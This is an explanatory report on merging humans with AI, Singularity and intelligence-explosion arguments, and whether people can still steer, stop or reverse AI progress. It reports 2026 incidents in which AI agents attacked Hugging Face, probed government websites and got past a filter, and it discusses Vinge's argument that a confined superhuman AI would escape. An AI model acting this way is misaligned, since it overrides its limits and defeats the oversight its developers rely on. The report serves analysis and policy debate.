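# Merging humans with AI: the hope of a golden age and the threshold after which human control is in doubt

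## What integration with AI means, from phones to brain implants

Merging humans with AI is the idea that people should, or inevitably will, join their minds to artificial intelligence closely enough to share its abilities. Its best-known advocates are the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil; Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants; and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. According to the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, Musk argues that continuing progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller add that it is much less clear how people would do this.

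Whether joining people to AI would make the future better is a separate question from whether people would still be in charge of it. A person with an AI brain implant might live very well but make few decisions herself. Both questions become harder to answer near a supposed threshold, usually called the Singularity, after which people can no longer foresee, steer or reverse the course of events.

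In this report, integration is the general term for how closely people and AI are joined. Augmentation is any means of raising a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be, such as a device, drug, gene or software. A merge is augmentation in which an AI system becomes a working part of a person's thinking.

### Degrees of integration

The loosest form of integration is consulting a chatbot. A tenant pastes in a letter from her landlord and asks what it obliges her to do. She and the chatbot exchange information only as fast as she can read and type. She can ignore the answer or take it to a lawyer, and if she gave up the chatbot tomorrow she would lose only some convenience. It is debatable whether using it has improved her mind. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which gets a multiplication right by doing the arithmetic for the user, without making her any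 better at it. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a tool outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. Judged by results, though, a person and a tool can do very well together. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

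Relying on an AI assistant all day is a different habit, because the assistant gives advice without being asked. Erler and Müller describe a proposal by the ethicists Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen for a system that would constantly monitor a person's body, mental states and surroundings, warn her of likely biases in her decisions, and suggest the best course given her stated values. The advice still arrives through her senses, so the link is hardly faster, but she becomes more dependent on it. She gets less practice at judging for herself, and any slant in the advice affects dozens of small decisions a day. Erler and Müller mention, for example, a manufacturer that programs the device to favour its own interests. She can switch the device off whenever she likes, but her old habits of judgement might not return immediately.

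A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Reading came first, and people with paralysis have used implanted electrodes to operate a tablet computer by thought. Erler and Müller add that such patients can also control wheelchairs, speech synthesizers and robotic limbs. AI software interprets the recordings. The gain in speed is enormous for someone who cannot move or speak, but less obvious for a healthy user, because a reading implant speeds up only what the user sends, and the replies still come in through the eyes. Removing an implant requires surgery, and the implant itself carries risks of scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage. Headsets that pick up brain activity from outside the skull avoid those risks but give a coarser signal.

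A two-way implant can stimulate the brain as well as record from it. Erler and Müller, relying on literature from around 2020, place such devices at the research and development stage, and report military interest in using stimulation to disrupt pain and regulate fear in soldiers. For example, a soldier's implant might detect rising fear and damp it. The signal sent to the brain would be crude, closer to a volume knob than to a sentence, but I would not measure this step by speed anyway.

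Up to this point, everything the machine contributed reached the person through her senses, so she could examine it and reject it. Brain stimulation can change what she feels, and through that what she wants, before she can consider the change. Switching the device off stops the stimulation but does not undo the decisions she made while it was on.

Integration becomes a merge when the AI does part of a person's thinking. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that phones are "a little slow" and that people would like thoughts from the cloud to appear in their brains without the wait to type. A diagnosis would occur to a doctor just as her own ideas do. Kurzweil means it as reassurance when he says he expects this to feel the same as thinking does now, but if borrowed thoughts feel like the doctor's own, she cannot weigh them as advice. Losing the connection would be more like a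 brain injury than like losing a phone. No device does this today. In an interview for TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, Kurzweil said that the merge would not require surgery, and according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), he has joined Subsense, a four-year-old company whose brain interface involves snorting nanoparticles.

Whole brain emulation, which nobody has yet achieved, means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. In the usual thought experiment, technicians scan a dying woman's brain in enough detail for a program to reproduce its workings, and the resulting mind has her memories. Such a mind could run as fast as its hardware allowed, but it would depend entirely on that hardware, and whoever owned the computer could pause, copy or delete it. If the scan destroyed the original brain, the process could not be reversed.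 "Integration" is a slightly odd word for this, since no living brain remains for the machine to join, but people have many of the same hopes for it.

### Augmentation without a machine

Biological augmentation does not involve a computer. Vinge listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human level: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He noted that only the first three depend on progress in computer hardware.

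A drug that sharpened memory would be a mild form of biological enhancement, and its effects would wear off. Reprogenetics, the choosing or editing of future children's genes, is a drastic form when used to raise their expected intelligence. The change is permanent, the child has no say in it, and some twenty years pass before she can do any research. Some supporters hope for strong intelligence amplification, a large rise in problem-solving ability, for example from average to genius. Such a person would still read and type like everybody else, so her link to AI would be no faster. But she also wouldn't have a new dependence on a server, a subscription or a company that can alter part of her mind with an update, which is much of the appeal to people who distrust AI.

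### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Erler and Müller quote, does not specify what the mind is made of or whether it is conscious, so an augmented human could qualify. A program such as AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is superior only at those games.

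Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. If a shopkeeper sets an AI to raise her sales and finds it misleading her customers, she has an alignment problem, even if the AI could explain why she would object. Merging complicates alignment because the human overseer's judgement is no longer separate from the AI. The person would be checking the AI with judgement that the AI partly supplies.

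Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He pointed to how people treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human ability working as specialised parts inside much larger ones.

### Two golden ages

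Advocates of merging humans with AI often promise a golden age, a lasting time of plenty and good lives. An older use of "golden age" in this debate implies nearly the opposite.

In 1969 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent published *The Coming of the Golden Age*, subtitled "A View of the End of Progress". Two Caltech scientists, Dickerson and Delbrück, reviewed it the following year and summarized its argument. Stent held that progress needs people with a strong drive to master the outside world, and that this drive develops in conditions of insecurity. But progress makes societies safe and prosperous, and parents in such societies raise children with less of the drive, so progress gradually destroys its own cause. Meanwhile, chemistry and biology have few deep problems left, and physics, though it has no natural end, becomes too expensive and too obscure to hold anyone's interest. Unless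 war intervenes, the result is a society like Stent's idea of Polynesia, free from toil and grief, in which a few driven people keep the economy running for everyone else. Stent also foresaw brain technology being used to wire people's pleasure centres, so an implant that writes to the brain could serve his golden age as easily as Kurzweil's.

The magazine Reason later found an echo of this picture in the science writer John Horgan's expectation that society will drift into bored hedonism once the great discoveries are over. Dickerson had been unpersuaded from the start. He pointed out that farming had also released people from a daily struggle for survival, and most of them did not become idle. The surplus supported artisans, and later cities and writing. He thought natural selection had favoured curiosity in its own right, so that it would outlast hardship. This seems a good reply to Stent's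 psychology, but a weaker one to the claim that some sciences have only so much to find.

Vinge kept the outcome Stent had predicted but gave it a different cause. In his version, progress ends because engineers never work out the software for a mind. Hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, since nobody can automate the design work needed to improve it further, and no machine ever develops a mind. Vinge wrote that people would probably regard the result as a golden age, "and it would also be an end of progress". He also noted that Stent had named the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as enough to break his own forecast.

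Vinge (2007) returned to the subject in more detail in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He called a world without the Singularity the Age of Failed Dreams, in which large software projects keep failing and demand for better hardware dries up. One of his three scenarios for what follows is called "The Golden Age". Population falls peacefully to around 3 billion, and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. Education is the main cause, helped by research into longer and healthier lives. People then have thousands of years to catch up on the insights they missed while technology was advancing quickly. Vinge's golden age is livelier than Stent's Polynesia. He liked this scenario but did not expect it. He found a cycle of disasters and recoveries much more plausible, and still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

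In the other sense, the golden age lies beyond the threshold and people reach it by merging. In 1993 Vinge described this as the best that anyone could ask for. Humans would become their own successors, live as long as they liked, and have a golden age "that also involved progress". People who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps given the appearance of being in charge. Kurzweil forecasts such an age. He expects the Singularity around 2045 and, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a world without poverty, disease or want afterwards.

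These two hopes call for opposite policies. Anyone who wants the golden age without superhuman minds should oppose building them in any form, including by merging humans with AI, at least if the merge is good enough to deliver what its advocates promise. Anyone who wants the golden age beyond the threshold should speed up work on the interfaces, and will regard a permanent halt as the loss of nearly everything worth having. The two groups can agree about chatbots and about implants that let a paralysed person use a tablet, but they disagree once the machine starts to add superhuman thinking.

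Neither policy is easy to carry out. Vinge believed that each advance gave such a great competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure someone else got there first. His quiet golden age comes about because engineers fail, not because governments choose it. People who want it today have to show that governments and companies can agree not to build something they are capable of building. Merge advocates have to show that people could cross the threshold and still have a say afterward.

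The debate has produced four main positions. Advocates of the merge hold that people will share in AI's benefits and keep some control by joining with it; Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine humanity keeping its collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of man and machine. Others would first make people smarter, largely by biological means, and build superhuman AI only when there are people able to handle it. Some critics of both positions argue that augmentation would itself add to the danger. Others hold that even a merge that worked exactly as planned would not preserve us, because the result would no longer be human.

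## The threshold after which human control is in doubt

The writers who introduced the idea of the Singularity described several different events. People lose control in some of them and lose only the ability to predict the future in others.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest source is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who died in 1957, by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, often because its value goes to infinity. Ulam did not mention thinking machines, and he left it unclear which of the two men used the word. Just before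 describing the conversation, he quoted von Neumann's fear that people might lose interest in science, so the original remark is at least as close to Stent's end of progress as to a takeover by computers.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is odd, because people would be relying on the machine's advice to ensure that they could rely on the machine.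 Good still wanted one built soon, because he believed that human survival depended on it. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, because other machines would design them.

Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the threshold. Without it, he wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Two of his four routes to such intelligence, intimate interfaces and improved biology, work by enhancing people. On his account, merging could not be a way to avoid the threshold, because a successful merge would cross it. He expected the human routes to be easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

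Vinge described what follows as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He disputed the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have more than eleven days for every second of the masters' thinking, and over years of this he would surely find a way out. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, but he expected that rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. The prisoner argument assumes that the machine wants to escape, but the competition argument would apply even if it didn't, because rival companies and governments would still have a motive to build the more able machines.

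### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating-change school. Its members hold that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes will greatly underestimate it. In the strong version of this view, technological change follows smooth curves, and forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

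Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the event-horizon school, which takes its name from the boundary of a black hole. Vinge had written that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now led to things they could not imagine. According to the school's strong version, nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear, because a forecaster would have to be at least as clever as those minds.

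Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which focuses on the feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. The threshold is an average of one. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others on average, a single improvement would lead to about ten in all before the process died out. At 1.1, the process would keep growing until something else stopped it.

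The moderate claims of the three schools support one another, but the strong ones conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Someone who extends today's curves to 2099 assumes both that forecasting still works after smarter minds arrive and that those minds do not speed anything up. Kurzweil's dated forecasts therefore contradict Vinge's claim that we cannot predict what happens after that point.

The strong event-horizon claim goes too far. A weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but she can predict with great confidence that it will beat her. Knowing what a mind is trying to achieve permits some forecasts even when we cannot understand its methods, though this is little help if nobody knows its goal. How far ahead someone can see also depends on their own abilities. If merging worked, a merged person might foresee developments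 that her unaugmented neighbour could not, and the two would reach the horizon at different times.

### Losing prediction, steering and reversal

People might lose three abilities relevant to human control, each with its own threshold. They cross the prediction threshold when they can no longer say, even roughly, what will happen. They cross the steering threshold when nothing they could do would move events in a direction they had chosen. They cross the reversal threshold when they can no longer restore what they had before.

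People can control a machine without being able to predict what it will do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep more intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Suppose a laboratory runs a program that invents new materials. Nobody there can predict what it will invent next, but a technician still has control because she can cut the power and nothing leaves the building without her approval. She keeps that control only if she notices trouble in time and has the authority to act, and if the program has not copied itself elsewhere or persuaded her to wait.

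People can also lose control of events that they can still predict. If several countries were racing to automate their armies, every government might see that human commanders would soon be too slow to matter. Each might prefer to stop, but not alone, and have no way to make the others stop. Vinge gave this kind of reason for thinking that a ban on superhuman AI would fail.

The ability to undo what has happened is also separate from the ability to direct what happens. A company that publishes the complete files of an AI model can still decide what its next model will be like, but it cannot recall the copies that strangers have downloaded. A stock exchange, by contrast, may be unable to direct its members' trading programs during ten minutes of chaos but able to cancel the trades afterwards.

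Being unable to predict the future is fairly ordinary. Few people in 1990 could have described the internet of 2026, but that alone did not take away their say over it. The wall that Vinge's science-fiction writers felt is therefore evidence only that people would lose the ability to predict, which is the mildest loss. His case that they would lose control has to rest on his arguments about the prisoner and competition.

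### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

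1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

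When Chalmers presented the argument as a talk, a critic on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he refused to define his terms. The critic took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the conclusion almost empty. Chalmers's paper defines the terms and narrows the clause. A fundamental limit on intelligence, for example, does not count as a defeater, because it would make one of the premises false.

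Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that the brain does something no ordinary computer can, and others that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that for his purposes intelligence is a matter of behaviour. A machine that produces superintelligent results will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. This is a fair reply as far as control is concerned, but whether an emulation is conscious matters a lot to people who hope to live on as one.

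The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, at least without genetic engineering, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just brought humans to or near the limit of possible intelligence, though an opponent could argue that it has.

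The argument then depends on the third premise, and on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names diminishing returns as the most serious threat to this thesis. A 10% gain in one generation might yield 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Those gains would never stop, but compounded they would total only about 21%. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance, which suggests to him that small differences in ability can have large effects.

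The comparison with Turing seems weak. It shows that one increase in ability can make a large difference to what a person produces, but the proportionality thesis requires the same to hold at every later step, when the easy improvements have been made and the remaining problems are harder. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed mild regret that none had concentrated on this thesis.

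Another objection is that an explosion in one ability may not spread to others. Chalmers points out that the argument needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. Other abilities people care about, like doing science, waging war, making peace or being happy, will grow only if they correlate with that one. He expects science to keep pace more readily than happiness. If he is right, people could still control much of human life for quite a while after an explosion in programming.

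Chalmers's definition of AI+ includes a human brain with an implant, if it thinks better than any present human. Such a brain might discover further enhancements. But he suspects that this could be only a first stage, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits too. At some point the biological core would have to be replaced, or wholly artificial systems would overtake it. That suspicion is a problem for the hope of keeping up by merging, even if the rest of the argument is wrong.

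Chalmers quotes Good's paragraph but stops just before the proviso that the machine be docile. He does not need the proviso, because he concludes only that superintelligence will exist, and none of his premises concerns who would control it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) separates three theses about the Singularity, namely that there will be an explosion, that the result will be unfriendly, and that nobody can prevent it. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that somebody decides to stop.

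### A model of runaway growth

A short equation makes the dispute about diminishing returns more exact. Let I stand for the intelligence of the best available designers, human or machine, and suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^p.

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how strongly present intelligence feeds back into further gains.

With p = 1, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, so growth is exponential. If I starts at 1 and c is 0.05 a year, then I = e^(0.05t), which doubles about every 14 years and never reaches infinity. With p = 2, dividing both sides by I² and integrating gives I = 1/(1 − 0.05t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 20, so I diverges at 20 years. The first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 20 years. With p = 0.5, returns diminish, and I = (1 + 0.025t)².

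| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | diverges |

Yudkowsky had used the same pattern of halving intervals in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work, and the designers run on the computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite. Chalmers adds that physics would prevent any real quantity from going to infinity. The model must therefore break down at some point before the four years are up, but the divergence does not show when.

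An exponent above 1 does not guarantee a sudden explosion, either. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, the divergence comes after 200 years, so people who agree that intelligence feeds on itself at an accelerating rate can still disagree about whether it will happen in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Divergence also differs from loss of control, because the equation doesn't represent who gives the orders. The value of I could rise steeply in a machine that does exactly what its operators want, and anyone able to cut off its supply of electricity or chips could set c to zero. People can also lose control without an explosion. Suppose they can supervise designers only up to I = 10. The designers pass that level after 18 years with p = 2, after 46 with p = 1, and after about 86 with p = 0.5, where the percentage growth rate keeps falling. In all three cases the supervisors lose control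 unless they improve as well.

The speed of growth determines how long people have to react. In the p = 2 case, I takes nine years to grow from 2 to 20, but less than eleven months to grow from 20 to 200. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could respond during the first period, but the second would be over before the law passed.

### Has the explosion started?

Some of the people building AI think we have already crossed the threshold. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and he called the use of AI to speed up AI research a larval form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He also expected both the Singularity and the merging of humans with AI to happen gradually. Musk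 went further in January 2026, posting that we had entered the Singularity.

Altman's claim that we are past the event horizon makes more sense if it means that the feedback loop has started than if it is taken literally. An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which nothing returns, but Altman went on to predict what AI would be able to do in each of the next two years, and he urged people to solve the alignment problem and then share superintelligence widely. His forecasts show that he still thought AI's progress could be predicted, and he would hardly have recommended a course of action if he thought people could no longer influence the outcome.

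Investors are betting that AI has begun to improve itself, or soon will. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) lists several ventures built around self-improving AI, including Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Money on this scale is evidence of what investors believe, and it also makes self-improving AI more likely.

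A feedback loop can operate without sustaining itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what self-sustaining progress in AI would require. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given ability. By their account, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which in turn helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is measured as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself. If the figure is below 1%, progress peters out unless somebody keeps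 adding researchers or chips. This total elasticity corresponds to p in the equation above.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required ever more research. AI might differ because its product can do the research. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop would sustain itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. That is perhaps three-fifths of the strength the loop needs, and the loop has been getting stronger.

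The 9% rests on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which nobody outside the companies can properly check. The calculation also leaves out slower economic loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* shows that an economic loop of this kind and a technological one can together overcome diminishing returns. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself is compatible with very fast progress as long as companies keep spending more. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to disagree with Altman about the takeoff, but their result doesn't imply that the next few years will be calm.

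They also expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, producing growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency doubles and then stalls, because the other step still needs as much computing as before. While it is happening, such a spurt might look just like the beginning of an explosion. They also distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, which is an economic version of Chalmers's worry about correlation. AI could become superb at optimising code while hospitals and courts changed rather little.

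The kind of loop also matters for control. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the shortest loop involves only software, and its delay is the time needed to train a new model. Longer loops involve chip design and chip production, and the longest has to wait for new factories. A government could count new factories from the air, but a software explosion would take place inside existing data centres, where outsiders would have far less to see.

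In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and twenty other researchers took a more alarmed view in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The group includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and all signed in a personal capacity. They argue that automating research on the most advanced AI could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who do it now, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. They think preliminary evidence suggests that automated research could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less. They do not treat an intelligence explosion as certain. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they accept that hardware limits, work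 that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with today's partial automation, while Hinton and his co-authors are mainly concerned with what would happen after full automation. Neither group claims that an explosion is under way. Even a million copies of an AI researcher would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips are inconclusive. For now, the evidence favours the view that the self-sustaining threshold lies ahead, at an unknown distance, and that AI developers are moving towards it.

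### Whether developers can still stop

The pauses in AI training in 2026 offer a practical test of steering. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had several times reached real computer systems during testing. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then made a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

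A longer pause followed. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

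So developers could still stop, and they did, even though it put them at some disadvantage. This is evidence against the claim that we have already passed the point where humans can no longer steer AI. It also fits Chalmers's guess that an intelligence explosion, if prevented, would most likely be prevented by a decision to stop.

But each pause was one company's decision about its own models and could not have stopped the whole field. When Chalmers discussed these questions at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block advanced AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. Vinge made the same argument, and a pause by one company does not refute it. A better test would be a pause that several rival companies joined and kept to, and that someone outside those companies could verify.

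The pauses are also little evidence that people could stop a more capable system. The agents of 2026 could get past a filter, but when the company shut down the run, it stayed shut down. A system like Vinge's prisoner would have prepared for the shutdown in advance. Reversing development is also harder than stopping it, because a company that pauses keeps its trained models and its knowledge of how to make them, as does everyone else.

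### What a crossing would look like

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, proposes as one landmark a system that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Reaching this landmark would establish only that the work no longer needs people. The AI company might still choose the successor's aims, inspect it and refuse to run it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do alone from research that it does alone, since law or habit might keep people in the job.

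The sign of an explosion would be progress that kept speeding up while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Nobody can observe this directly, because companies keep adding both. Analysts would have to subtract the effect of these additions, but companies mostly do not publish the necessary figures on spending, computing and the share of advances made by AI. Even with good figures, analysts might recognize an explosion late. In the table above, the explosive path stands at 1.33 after five years and the fizzling one at 1.27, a difference too small for any existing measure of intelligence to detect reliably.

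The clearest sign that people can no longer steer AI would be a failed attempt to do so. Someone with authority might order a system to halt and find that it carries on, or that it halts but a rival's system replaces it within weeks. Signs that people can no longer reverse course would include copies running where no one can reach them, or services that no longer work without AI because the people who used to run them have left. All these signs appear after the threshold has been crossed, which is a good reason to test for them deliberately instead of waiting for an emergency.

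A gradual crossing is harder to notice. There might be no failed order, because people might stop giving orders they expected to be expensive or pointless. It could also leave people less able to monitor AI. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta and another of Hinton's co-authors, said that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents and that human ability alone has limits, according to a Korean report by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*. An overseer who depends on one AI to monitor another may receive reassuring reports for some time after she has lost control. If she had merged with AI, the same problem would arise within her own mind.

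The July attack is discouraging on this point. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. So for about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know what its own systems had done, even though the attack was sudden.

Hinton and his co-authors want auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting of how much research AI does, limits on the pace of progress, and the power to halt dangerous experiments. Auditors could measure a slow change that no single incident would reveal. Regular drills would also help: if a laboratory had to run for a week each year without its AI researchers, its managers would learn how much of the work people could still do and how far stopping set them back. A setback that grew every year would be a warning that people were losing the practical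 ability to stop, even though they still formally had that option.

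## The case for merging with AI

Advocates of merging with AI would improve human minds to help people oversee AI systems that outmatch them. They offer five main arguments, which rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one may still accept the others.

### Keeping up

Musk's main argument does not require AI to be hostile. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he told a conference in Dubai in 2017 that computers could process a trillion bits per second while people managed ten. Verdict reports that when he presented Neuralink's implant in July 2019 he said, "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind." A fast enough interface, he added, would let people go along for the ride and give them the option of merging. Spelled out, the argument is:

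1. AI will become far more able than any unaided person, even if it does no harm.
2. People who are far less able than whoever runs the world have no real say in it.
3. A fast enough brain interface would give people AI's abilities.
4. So people who want a say need the option of merging.

In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk compares unaided people to gorillas and chimpanzees, which humans pushed into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them. But a client can direct a lawyer who knows far more law than she does, because the lawyer has a duty to act on her instructions. Humans never had such a duty to gorillas. If AI is aligned to follow people's instructions in the same way, they can keep directing it without implants. If it isn't, an implant would give it direct access to the brains of people it might harm. Musk's argument doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to have surgery in either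 case.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, has a good reply. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2024 interview that wherever any competition remains, the side that hands all its decisions to machines will win. The client may still have the right to instruct her lawyer, but she will lose to opponents whose lawyers don't wait for instructions, and after enough losses she will stop giving any. This could happen even if every AI were perfectly obedient.

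Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Verdict that people would do better to avoid competing with computers and rely on human strengths such as emotional intelligence and creativity. His advice depends on machines continuing to lack those strengths, and he said only that they would "perhaps always" lack them.

Merging might not remain optional, though Musk presents it as a choice. Dean Ball, in his Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He hopes people will be able to refuse, but he doubts that markets alone would allow it and thinks governments would have to protect those who refuse.

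### One team

Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, starts from conflict. His argument has this form:

1. Two species that both want something only one can have will come into conflict.
2. Humans and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species.
3. Members of one team who care about each other's well-being avoid such conflict.
4. So humans and AI should become one team.

Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He thinks the alternative is for humanity to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

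He gives no reason why an AI would want to dominate anything. Rivalry among animals is a product of evolution, and engineers need not copy it. His defenders can reply that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere, so even an AI with no desire to dominate might come into conflict with people.

Joining might not end the conflict. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling has an implant whose AI was trained by a betting company to keep him playing. The man and the AI share a body and a bank account, but they still have different goals, and the AI can now tempt him from inside his own head. Joining two agents ends the conflict between them only if it also gives them the same goals. That is the alignment problem, and engineers who could solve it for an implant could presumably solve it for a separate AI too.

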